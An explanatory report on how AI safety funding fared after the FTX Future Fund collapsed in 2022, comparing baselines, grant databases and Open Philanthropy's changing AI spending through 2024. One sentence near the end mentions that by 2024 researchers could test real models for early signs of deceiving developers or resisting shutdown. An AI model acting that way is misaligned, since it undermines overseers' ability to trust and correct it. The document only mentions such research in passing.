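# How quickly AI safety funding recovered after the FTX collapse, 2023 to 2024

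## Who paid for AI safety work before and after FTX failed

AI safety funding is money for research, policy work and training aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2022 most of the nonprofits doing this work relied on grants from a few private donors. The newest, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. Many grants it had promised were never paid, and recipients of earlier grants did not know whether they would have to return the money. Over the next two years older donors, governments and AI companies all put money into the field, only partly because of FTX.

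"AI safety" usually means keeping very powerful future systems from destroying humanity, as Kahn explained in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022). Racist or sexist software falls under a separate field, AI ethics. Kahn thought the split unhelpful, but people who track the funding tend to keep to it. For example, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases that runs to the end of 2024, leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labor market.

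### What the money buys, and why so few people pay for it

AI safety organizations spend money on staff, computing power, equipment and office space, in widely varying proportions. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses tax returns to compare two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long done theoretical work, spent $1.60 in total for every dollar of wages. Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models, spent $3.30, presumably partly because of computing bills.

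Both do technical AI safety research, which involves making AI systems safe and testing them. Others, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, work on policy. A further group does field-building, which means offering courses, fellowships, mentoring and events that bring people into the work. At AI Safety Camp, for example, newcomers do research under a mentor.

Little AI safety work earns revenue. Researchers mostly publish their results free, and a course meant to draw students into a small field cannot charge much without losing them. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind employ safety teams, but they pay for them out of investment or sales, and independent nonprofits receive none of that money. Most academic AI safety groups seem to have relied on the same philanthropic funds as everyone else, even though governments finance a large part of basic science in the United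 States and Britain. The *Overview* puts other academic funding at about $1 million in an ordinary year, but the model behind that guess gives a range of $220,000 to $64 million, depending mainly on how much neighboring research is included.

AI safety work relied on a small part of philanthropy. Most of the large donors either had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation does the most good, or shared its view of AI. By 2022 many of the movement's leading figures had come to give great weight to risks of human extinction. Few rich people outside that circle saw AI safety as a cause to give to. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) recalled that other grantmakers almost entirely neglected the subject in the early years, and he still saw little other philanthropic money in March 2024. Berger ran the largest funder in the field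 and had been trying to persuade others to join, so he was well placed to know.

AI safety depended on a few donors whose money came largely from technology shares and cryptocurrency, and both fell in 2022. The donors best able to step in when FTX failed had therefore just become considerably poorer themselves. The assets available to Berger's organization dropped by roughly half over the year, much of it because Meta's stock price fell. In 2023, EA Funds, which runs several smaller charitable funds, attributed some of the decline in individual donations to the same markets.

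### The four funders of 2022

Open Philanthropy was the largest. It grew out of GiveWell, an evaluator of charities, and became independent in 2017. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, his wife, whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplies most of the money. Kahn called Open Philanthropy the Moskovitz family foundation, which is near the mark but blurs who decides. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Good Ventures has no employees and largely relies on Open Philanthropy's staff to research and recommend grants. The couple keep the final say over their own money. AI risk sits in what Open Philanthropy now calls its global catastrophic risks portfolio, together with biosecurity and related field-building; until 2023 the label was "longtermist". Anyone using the organization's headline figures has to separate AI from the rest. (It renamed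 itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune with Skype. It began in 2019 and calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it runs the application process and the donor makes the gifts. In the second half of 2022, six outside assessors each judged how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, Tallinn decided how far to defer to each assessor, and software turned those judgments into amounts, which he could then adjust. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists Tallinn as the only funder. The largest sum, $2,179,000, went to the Alignment Research Center, a technical AI safety nonprofit. The same list has $437,000 for an election-reform group and $482,000 for Pronatalist.org, so the fund also supports other causes, though people in the field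 regard it as a pillar of AI safety.

Small projects and individuals went to the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four funds under EA Funds. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, which suits someone who wants a few months to retrain or try out a research idea. Open Philanthropy's median is about $257,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported making about 250 grants worth some $10 million in 2022, across AI and other risks. The fund was less independent than it looked, since Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of its money that year and also employed its chair.

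The new FTX Future Fund got its money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, with major contributions from three of his colleagues, according to its launch announcement (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its interests included the safe development of AI, pandemics, better institutions and economic growth. The team wanted to move fast and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. It tested ways of letting other people choose grants on its behalf, and received about 1,700 applications in an open call that closed on 21 March. Its AI grants ranged from $30,000 for prizes at a computer-vision conference to $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant.

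The funders supported some of the same organizations. The Alignment Research Center, for instance, received $1.25 million from the Future Fund as well as Tallinn's grant, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which summarized reporting by the New York Times in December 2022. When FTX failed, such organizations lost one of several backers, while students and new projects funded only by the Future Fund lost all their funding.

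The same report put FTX's gifts and promises to AI groups at more than $530 million, but $500 million of that was an investment by Bankman-Fried and his associates in Anthropic, a company that builds large AI models and also studies their safety. Grants to AI safety organizations were a small fraction of the total.

### From launch to bankruptcy

The Future Fund lasted about nine months. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) dates the resignation to the 11th, but Reynolds's story was already out that morning.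 In their letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." The FTX companies filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down on Friday 11 November, according to Axios' *FTX starts bankruptcy proceedings and Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO* (2022).

After FTX failed, grantees still waiting for their money would almost certainly never receive it; an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the unpaid promises came to about $90 million. Those already paid faced a possible "clawback", because a US bankruptcy court can order the return of payments a company made in the 90 days before it filed, in this case since mid-August 2022. Earlier payments were less at risk, but perhaps not entirely safe. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic-preparedness group, discovered that its $25,000 grant from May had come from North Dimension,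 one of more than 130 entities in the bankruptcy. It had already spent that money, but it had not spent a further $350,000 that arrived in August and told Bloomberg it had no immediate plans to.

In February 2023 FTX's new management asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused, without mentioning the Future Fund by name. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, told Howcroft that April that none of the grantees he had spoken to had received a formal demand. But the estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims, so grantees could not be sure of keeping the money until late 2024. During Bankman-Fried's trial, GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reported on FTX's efforts to recover money and singled out $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

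OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The field lost a major donor in the same month that it began to attract far more public and political attention, which makes it hard to compare funding before and after the collapse. If funding was higher in 2024 than in 2022, donors may have been replacing what FTX had promised, or they may have been giving new money that would have come even if FTX had survived. Yearly totals are not enough to determine which happened.

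### How to read a grant figure

Grant databases usually record commitments, the money funders have promised, rather than payments, the money recipients have received. In normal years the two differ mostly in timing, but in 2022 the difference could determine whether a grantee had an income. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant. The grant had not arrived when FTX collapsed, and he left on 1 February 2023 after failing to find another source of funding. His $158,000 is therefore included in a count of commitments but not of payments.

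Many grants also run for several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy promised about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A database that records the whole sum under 2021 shows a spike that year and nothing afterwards, although the center has a little over $2 million a year to spend throughout. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate partly for this reason, so a single low year is weak evidence of a cut. Multi-year grants also meant that the FTX collapse disrupted payments due in later years. The news organization ProPublica had a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation with installments due in April 2023 and April 2024, and Fortune (2022) reported that both were on hold within days of the bankruptcy.

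When Open Philanthropy gives to the Long-Term Future Fund and the fund then pays a researcher, the same dollar appears in both funders' records, so adding their totals counts it twice. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* corrects for this by subtracting Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's total.

The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy also raised their funding bars, the minimum expected benefit per dollar that a grant must offer. The Long-Term Future Fund's bar is unusually explicit. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average clears a threshold, which used to lie between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. An application that scored 2.6 would have passed before the change but not after it. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made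 money look plentiful. Berger wrote that the same proposal would not have passed after the collapse. A higher bar can leave a particular applicant worse off than in 2022 even while the field's total funding is rising.

Whether AI safety funding recovered after the collapse depends on the level used for comparison, whose money is counted, and who could receive it. The actual 2022 level is what AI safety work received that year, including the Future Fund money that arrived. The projected 2022 level is what funders and recipients, before November, expected the field to receive in that year and the years after. People had started degrees, hired staff and turned down other work based on the projected level. Funding could return to the actual level fairly soon and still fall well short of what those people had expected. It could also pass either level because of government or company money that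 a small nonprofit couldn't apply for.

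## Choosing the 2022 level to measure against

The date when AI safety funding recovered depends on which of four amounts serves as the baseline. The actual level is what AI safety organizations received in 2022. The projected level has two versions, which are what the Future Fund planned to give and what other funders expected it to give in time. What funders promised in 2022 lies between the actual and projected levels, because it includes promises that the Future Fund made but never kept. If organizations had raised $110 million in a later year, they would probably have matched what they received in 2022 but not what they were promised, and they would have been further still from either projection.

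### What funders committed

Stephen McAleese, who wrote *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, keeps a spreadsheet of grants from the main AI safety funders, along with some large individual gifts. The 2023 version lists a total of $118.7 million for 2022 and $90.8 million for 2021. The spreadsheet leaves out government programs, companies' own research budgets and most academic grants. About $32 million of the 2022 total is McAleese's estimate for the Future Fund between February and August. The remaining $87 million or so is from everyone else, including Open Philanthropy, whose AI grants are hard to separate from the rest of its giving.

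He reached the $32 million by going through the fund's public grants database. His total for the months up to June is about $20 million, which matches the fund's own count. The Future Fund's June 2022 update lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. AI received the most grants of any subject but only 15% of the money, less than biosecurity ($30 million) or the effective altruism movement ($34 million).

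Most of the AI grants were small and came from outside the fund's staff. The fund had given more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Of the 76 AI grants, regrantors made 60, worth $11 million in total. Another 15, worth $5 million, came from the open call for applications. The staff found the remaining grant, of roughly $4 million, themselves.

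McAleese counts no grants dated after 1 August 2022 because, he writes, many donations made after 11 August had to be returned in the bankruptcy. "Had to" is too strong, since as of April 2023 the lawyer Mark Felger knew of no formal demand to the grantees he had spoken to. The cutoff also fits poorly with the data, because the database gives the date of the grant, whereas the estate's ability to reclaim money depended on when FTX paid it. A grant promised in May is therefore in McAleese's total even if the fund never paid it, or paid it in September, in which case the estate could have asked for it back.

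In *FTX grants*, a surviving copy of the list, each entry has a recipient, a date, an amount and a description. The entries for 27 July 2022 include $95,000 for Apart Research, a new AI safety organization, $50,000 for a master's degree at the London School of Economics and $32,000 for an architecture student. Three unrelated recipients are unlikely to have been paid on the same day, so the dates probably show when the fund approved or recorded grants in batches. Entries could also disappear from the public list. A reader of the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had been on the website on 31 August but was no longer there. Nobody from the fund seems to have explained why.

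McAleese warns that $32 million could be too high if FTX left many of the grants unpaid. But as a measure of money promised, it may well be too low, because the fund kept making grants for three months after his cutoff. His figures imply about $12 million in AI grants between mid-June and the start of August. At that pace, the fund would have promised roughly another $27 million before it closed, and the field's total for 2022 would be about $145 million. That extrapolation is generous, because part of the $12 million may come from differences between his definition of an AI safety grant and the fund's.

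Some grants filed under other headings presumably also paid for AI safety work or drew people into it. The fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, to distribute among several causes, and $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship for talented high school students. But *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* says $6 million of the fund's money went to problems with large language models "such as production of misinformation", a subject that McAleese's definition leaves out. An estimate of the fund's AI safety spending could therefore be a few million dollars higher or lower without being wrong.

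### How much of the money arrived

How much recipients actually received depends on how much of the promised money the Future Fund paid out, and the only evidence on that covers all its causes together. Forbes reported that the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, had given $160 million by September 2022, five times McAleese's figure for AI. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) also gives $160 million, but describes it as what the fund's staff had committed by 1 September, and adds over $50 million from regrantors.

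The higher total, $210 million, probably counts the regrants twice. In mid-June the fund had committed $132 million, including regrants, and expected to grant about $25 million more soon. That would bring the total to about $157 million, close to the $160 million reported for September. To reach $210 million, the fund would have had to commit almost $80 million in eleven weeks without running an open call.

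Bloomberg's unnamed source put the unpaid promises at about $90 million. The fund would then have paid about $70 million (44%) if it had promised $160 million in all, or $120 million (57%) if it had promised $210 million. At those rates, AI safety recipients would have received $14 million to $18 million of the $32 million promised to them, and the field as a whole would have received $101 million to $105 million.

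That is probably a little low. The $90 million would include promises from September and October, which the fund had the least time to pay, and McAleese's count stops before then. Regrants may also have been paid faster than most grants, since the fund usually approved them within 72 hours and two-thirds were for less than $50,000, though quick approval didn't guarantee quick payment. A reasonable range for the actual 2022 level is $100 million to $119 million. The upper end assumes that FTX paid every AI grant McAleese counted.

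Press reports do little to narrow the range, because journalists often treated promises as payments. A news story based on Reuters, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, reports that the fund had spent $132 million by June 2022, but that is the fund's figure for grants and investments made, whether or not they had been paid. Fortune made the opposite error, reporting that the fund would be unable to honor "most" of its committed grants when the departing staff had written "many".

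The paid baseline is uncertain for two further reasons. First, organizations could receive money and later have to return it. FTX's estate wanted $6.5 million back from the Center for AI Safety, which equals a fifth of McAleese's whole estimate for the Future Fund. Second, the $87 million from other donors counts commitments, some of them spread over several years. Correcting only the Future Fund's part makes the total more realistic, but the total still does not show what every organization had in the bank.

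### Why $530 million is the wrong baseline

The $500 million invested in Anthropic does not belong in a count of 2022 grants. It is included in the largest figure in circulation, the New York Times's total of more than $530 million for over 70 AI-related organizations. Anyone who used that total as the 2022 level would conclude that the field had lost most of its money.

Unlike a grant, the $500 million investment in Anthropic bought shares that the investor hoped to sell for a profit. Anthropic could also spend the money on whatever it needed, including computing power to train commercial models. McAleese estimated that Anthropic's safety team cost between $6 million and $32 million a year, so counting the safety part of the company's budget would still include only a small fraction of the investment.

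The collapse also did not take this money away from AI safety research, because Anthropic had already received it. FTX's creditors had a claim to the shares, which they could sell to another investor without Anthropic returning any money. Anthropic therefore had no budget shortfall like those of the students and nonprofits whose grants went unpaid.

Including the investment would also distort comparisons with later years. For consistency, later totals would have to include the money Anthropic raised afterwards, and McAleese puts its venture capital at over $7 billion. AI safety funding would then seem to have recovered many times over because one company attracted investors, even if nonprofits received nothing extra. Without the investment, the New York Times figure falls to about $30 million, close to McAleese's $32 million. Both figures probably come from the fund's own published list,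 so their agreement is little evidence that the grants were paid.

### What the Future Fund planned to give

The fund's launch announcement gave a minimum of $100 million for 2022 and said the fund could in principle deploy up to $1 billion that year. It did not divide either amount between causes. If AI had received the same 15% share as in the first months, it would have received between $15 million and $150 million. Adding the other funders' $87 million gives between $102 million and $237 million for the field, a range too wide to be much use for dating the recovery.

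The June update allows a better estimate. By then the fund had passed its minimum, so only its spending for the rest of the year was uncertain. It had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to use by the autumn, and they had used $31 million, about 35% of it on AI. If they had spent the remaining $69 million in the same way, AI would have received another $24 million. The $25 million of grants that the staff expected to make soon would have added about $4 million at the overall rate of 15%. With the $20 million already committed, the total would have been $48 million for AI from the Future Fund and about $135 million for the field.

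The regrantors might not have spent all the money allotted to them. More than half had made no grants by June, though a few had used up their budgets and received more. The fund described its main aim for 2022 as testing ways of giving money away at scale. It was pleased with the regrantors but thought the open call had taken too much staff time for what it produced, so it had no plans to hold another in the next couple of months. The fund could spend the billion dollars if it found enough outstanding projects, but it had not promised to find that many.

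*Historical EA funding data* (2022) found $139.5 million in grants for catastrophic risks and other longtermist causes in roughly the first eight months of 2022, including $97 million from FTX. It estimated about $200 million for the full year but called its 2022 estimates "a bit speculative". The estimates cover far more than AI, but they are a useful record of what a careful outside observer expected that August, when the FTX fund was still growing and its money seemed secure.

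### What other funders expected later

Expectations for the years after 2022 were much larger. CryptoGlobe (2022) reported that when the fund opened, Bankman-Fried hoped to donate over a billion dollars in the next few years and more after that. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, a forecast that Berger admitted in 2024 had been very wrong in hindsight. FTX was valued at $32 billion, so the prediction assumed that its founders would give most of that away or that the company would keep growing.

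Berger used the forecast to work out how much more good a grant could do once FTX was gone. His argument starts from the idea that funders pay for the best projects first, so that each extra dollar goes to a slightly less promising one. Where Open Philanthropy has no clear data, it assumes by default that benefits grow with the logarithm of funding. If a field receives F dollars, the total benefit is

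B(F) = k ln F,

where k is a constant. The benefit of one more dollar is the derivative of this, k/F. A field with half the money has k/(F/2), or 2k/F, so an extra dollar does twice as much good. To see this with numbers, suppose a field expects $200 million. Another $1 million raises ln F by about 0.005. If the field expects only $100 million, the same $1 million raises it by about 0.010.

After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future money for catastrophic risks by more than half. This implied that the next dollar a donor gave would be worth more than twice as much as before. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy decided to aim to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. For its estimate to fall by more than half, it must have expected the Future Fund to give more than all other donors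 combined, itself included.

The result is very different if 2022 commitments are the baseline. Removing the Future Fund's $32 million from McAleese's total leaves 73% of the funding, and the same formula makes the marginal dollar worth about 1.37 times as much as before. So the collapse raised the value of a donation by a little over a third measured against that year's commitments, or by more than 100% measured against Open Philanthropy's forecast. People who disagree about whether the collapse was a moderate setback or a disaster may agree on all the facts but be using different baselines.

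The logarithm may not fit AI safety grants, and Berger presents it as a default without testing it on them. If the field had more money than capable people to hire, an extra dollar might have been worth little both before and after the collapse. If the field was so young that research groups needed a minimum size to achieve anything, losing half the money could have made an extra dollar less useful. The formula fits best when a funder has many possible projects whose quality declines steadily from best to worst. Open Philanthropy saw its catastrophic-risk grants in roughly this way, with a few far above its funding bar and others far below it.

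The forecast of tens of billions is harder to defend as a baseline. That money depended on a fortune that turned out to rest on fraud, so the field could return to its earlier condition without any donor replacing it. But people had made plans around the forecast, and they cared whether the promised growth would come from somewhere else.

Comparing the forecast with yearly totals requires a guess about how quickly the fund would have spent the money. Spending $20 billion over 20 years would be $1 billion a year. If 15% had gone to AI, the field would have received $150 million a year from the fund and $237 million in total, even without growth from other donors. Over 40 years, the fund's yearly contribution would be half as much. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from October 2023, puts the loss in average annual funding at several hundred million dollars compared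 with expectations a year earlier. Using this yearly figure requires less guesswork. If the loss was $300 million to $500 million across all causes, AI's 15% would be $45 million to $75 million, and the field's total would be $132 million to $162 million.

The share going to AI is the weakest assumption in these calculations. By McAleese's count, it had already risen to about 20% of the $160 million reported for September, and the Future Fund might have moved much more money to AI after ChatGPT came out if it had survived. If the share had reached 50%, AI would have received $250 million out of $500 million a year.

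The $119 million committed in 2022 is the most practical baseline for 2023 and 2024, because the grant databases also record commitments for those years. Comparing later commitments with the lower amount paid out in 2022 would make the recovery look faster than it was.

| Baseline | Level for the whole field | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid in 2022 | $100–119 million | McAleese's total, reduced in line with Bloomberg's $90 million of unpaid promises | Assumes that AI grantees fared like other FTX grantees; other funders' money is still a count of commitments |
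| Money committed in 2022 | $119 million; perhaps $145 million with promises made after July | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and the fund's grant list | Includes promises FTX never kept; the higher figure extrapolates from a few weeks |
| The Future Fund's plan for 2022 | About $135 million | FTX Future Fund launch announcement and June update | The fund published no target for AI, and many regrantors had not used their budgets |
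| What others expected it to give later | About $130–240 million a year, possibly more | Berger; *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* | Depends on guesses about timing and AI's share, and on a fortune that did not exist |

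## Counting Open Philanthropy's AI spending

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the $87 million that donors other than the Future Fund committed in 2022. Its public database lists 47 grants for that year under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", totaling about $72 million. With the Future Fund gone, the field's total for 2023 and 2024 depended heavily on whether Open Philanthropy gave more. This is hard to establish because its reviews of 2022 and 2023 give no total for AI, and the figures later published by staff and outsiders count different things. One outside analysis found that most kinds of technical grant fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024, while estimates by Open Philanthropy's own staff imply that technical grants doubled.

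### The grants of 2022

Three grants made up more than half of the $72 million. The largest, $14.5 million, went to projects on aligning deep learning systems, the type of software behind today's language models. Open Philanthropy had found these projects through an open call. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $13.3 million to study trends in AI and their effects, and Redwood Research received $10.7 million. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, each received about $5 million.

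AI was a small part of Open Philanthropy's record spending in 2022. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, put the organization's grants for all causes at over $650 million, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. Its assets halved that year, which affected global health first. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to charities that GiveWell recommends, after tentatively planning to give $500 million. Its catastrophic-risk spending grew in the same year. Berger wrote that, until then, a shortage of good projects had limited that spending more than a shortage of money had. With half the assets gone, money spent on AI more clearly reduced what was available for causes such as malaria, and in the fall of 2022 Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between global health and catastrophic risks.

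After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse to apply for help, and around the same time it paused new commitments to its catastrophic-risk portfolio. The pause is hard to see in the database, which lists about $12 million of AI grants dated November or December 2022. Staff had presumably agreed to some of these before the pause. Others look like help for Future Fund grantees. For example, the Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy in November, exactly the amount it had received from the Future Fund. If the second grant was meant to replace the first, the $119 million total for 2022 may include both, which would make the baseline slightly too high.

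### Flat grants and more staff in 2023

Open Philanthropy lifted the pause early in 2023. But Berger wrote in March 2024 that its catastrophic-risk grantmaking "hasn't increased much yet", and that it had expanded its staff more than its spending over the year. Across all causes, annual giving had risen to more than $750 million.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending seems to have fallen in 2023, so "hasn't increased much" was too favorable a description. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, over a third less than the $72 million in the database for 2022. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's 2024 classification of the same database, shows a similar drop, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, excluding policy work and tests of what AI models can do.

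Two unusually large grants in the spring of 2022, for deep learning projects and for MIT, account for much of the fall. Without them, the 2022 total would be about $45 million, almost the same as in 2023. Open Philanthropy seems to have kept its ordinary AI giving steady after the collapse. Any help it gave to FTX's former grantees in 2023 came out of that ordinary amount, so its published grants include no extra money to replace the $32 million the Future Fund had promised the field.

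In the fall of 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs in catastrophic-risk grantmaking. As of March 2024, it expected to fill 10 to 15 positions from that round. The new hires could do little for grantees in 2023, and many would still be learning the job for part of 2024.

### Why the money moved slowly

Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold while the number of program staff only doubled. Berger gave these figures as evidence that he had hired too slowly. Each person was handling about three and a half times as much money as before. A funder can manage this for some time by making larger grants, because a $5 million grant does not take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $50,000 one. But making larger grants is a poor way to fund a young field full of small groups. Giving away $50 million takes 30 grants at Open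 Philanthropy's average AI safety grant of $1.67 million, compared with 2,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund's median of $25,000.

Staffing was worst in technical AI safety. In 2021 all three people making these grants left for other jobs, including Nick Beckstead, who went on to the Future Fund. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, then handled the larger grants, such as Redwood Research's, and a colleague handled the smaller ones. Ajeya Cotra, who had been a researcher there, began making grants in the fall of 2022. Within weeks she was working full-time on applications from people who had lost their FTX funding, and she did not return to ordinary grantmaking until about late January. By October 2023 she had one colleague on the technical side, and her team thought it could double its giving fairly easily with more staff.

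Open Philanthropy did not add staff quickly enough. It looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety but failed to find one (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Cotra decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that very powerful systems would arrive within a few years. Peter Favaloro took over her grants late that year. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical research in 2024, which Berger judged "too slow" in retrospect. He also regretted that nobody had clearly been in charge of AI information security, which includes preventing the theft of companies' models, although Open Philanthropy had recognized its importance early.

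Besides hiring, his other explanation was that earlier technical grants had disappointed Open Philanthropy and made it reluctant to give more. He thought the organization had been slow to see that better AI models were changing what the research could achieve. For years researchers could mostly only reason about how an advanced system might deceive its developers or resist being turned off. By 2024 they could test for early signs of this in real models, so the poor results of earlier grants had become a bad guide to how new ones would do.

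Favaloro gave a slightly different account in an online reply to a critic. The critic had complained of "mixed messages" and guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical work. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending for a year or two. But when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund.

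Critics found this hard to reconcile with what they saw. Open Philanthropy was paying for courses and fellowships that brought hundreds of people into the field, but many of those people then found little money for research. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, written by a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2024, reports that usually more than two-thirds of the participants in each round of MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, applied to the fund afterwards, and that many or most of their applications were competitive. It also says that Open Philanthropy put little into technical work relative to its other catastrophic-risk grants, and that its AI safety grants were usually too large for an individual or a very small group. The writer was raising money for the fund and so had a reason to stress what others were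 neglecting.

Both accounts could be right. A $60,000 grant for a MATS graduate to do six months of research may be a good one for the Long-Term Future Fund but not an excellent, ready project for a funder whose median AI grant is four times that size. The disagreement is about whether Open Philanthropy should have had enough staff to make many more small grants, or to help small groups become large ones.

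Later events support the staffing explanation, though not conclusively. Open Philanthropy built a new technical team, opened a call for proposals worth at least $40 million, and more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Hiring more grantmakers would have changed little if the main shortage had been good projects. But AI models improved a great deal in that time, which gave researchers more to study. The supply of projects also depends partly on the funder. Several of the large grants of 2026 exist because staff urged organizations they already supported to propose bigger plans, which overworked grantmakers have little time to do.

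Open Philanthropy's own forecasts had also pointed to a faster expansion. In March 2024 Berger estimated that the set of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate the set would double in about 20 months and more than triple in three years. Unless that growth slowed, Open Philanthropy would have funded a shrinking share of the projects it considered worthwhile, even if it doubled its spending as planned.

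### Four figures for 2024

Different sources report that Open Philanthropy gave AI safety $28 million, $50 million, $63.6 million or $168 million in 2024, and all four figures may be correct.

The $28 million comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. It covers grants listed under AI in the public database through about October, excluding policy grants, which were identified mostly by their titles. *Brief analysis* also projects a full-year total of $10.8 million without grants for testing models, which made up about two-thirds of the $28 million. The reported 83% fall since 2022 is based on that projection. Scaling the whole $28 million to twelve months gives about $34 million.

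Part of the reported fall comes from a change in how Open Philanthropy categorized its grants. In 2022 it listed its support for MATS, about $5 million in four grants, under the AI heading. By May 2024 it was listing MATS under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its name for field-building. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* shows this for grants worth $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy also listed a fellowship at LASR Labs, another research training program, under that heading. Anyone who searches only the AI heading will find these programs in 2022 but miss them in 2024.

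The 2022 figure in that analysis is also broader than "technical" suggests. Subtracting the eight most obvious policy grants, worth $11 million, from the $72 million for that year leaves about $61 million, very close to the $62.1 million in the analysis. So its total almost certainly includes MATS and the $13.3 million for MIT's work on AI trends. Counting only research on making AI systems safe gives roughly $32 million, or $38 million with the Center for AI Safety, which does both research and field-building.

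The best estimate is probably that Open Philanthropy's technical funding rose by between a third and a little over a half, from between $32 million and $38 million in 2022 to $50 million in 2024, rather than falling by 80%. The staff's own figures suggest that it doubled. In October 2023, the technical team estimated that it had recommended about $25 million of technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. But $25 million looks too low for 2022, because the deep learning projects and Redwood Research account for that much by themselves.

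Berger described the $50 million as commitments to technical AI safety research projects, so it should leave out policy and general field-building. It covers the whole year, including the weeks after the outside analysis ended, and should also include grants that Open Philanthropy had agreed to but not listed publicly. Those differences are enough to explain the gap between $34 million and $50 million, although nobody has published a list showing how much each contributed.

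McAleese's $63.6 million estimate for Open Philanthropy is the hardest of the four to check. Longterm Wiki attributes the number to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese updated in January 2025 after going through the year's grant data. The wiki labels it "Total Funding Raised", which cannot be right because Open Philanthropy was directing more than ten times as much money across its causes. The number is plausible as an estimate of AI safety grants. It probably includes policy grants, since McAleese counts policy organizations as part of the field and Open Philanthropy also files policy work under AI. One example is Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million for fellowships and research at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

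If so, the most comparable figures are $72 million for 2022, $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. On the public record, Open Philanthropy's AI giving had made up most of its 2023 drop by the end of 2024 but was still a little below its 2022 level. Some of the remaining difference comes from the change in how it filed MATS and similar programs.

The public record was also becoming less complete. The database generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy advises for donors other than Good Ventures, and Berger put those donors' share at about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. If the share had been the same for AI, McAleese's figure would rise to about $75 million. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the largest joint project that year was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning. The missing money from outside donors therefore cannot explain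 why the last of the four figures is so much higher.

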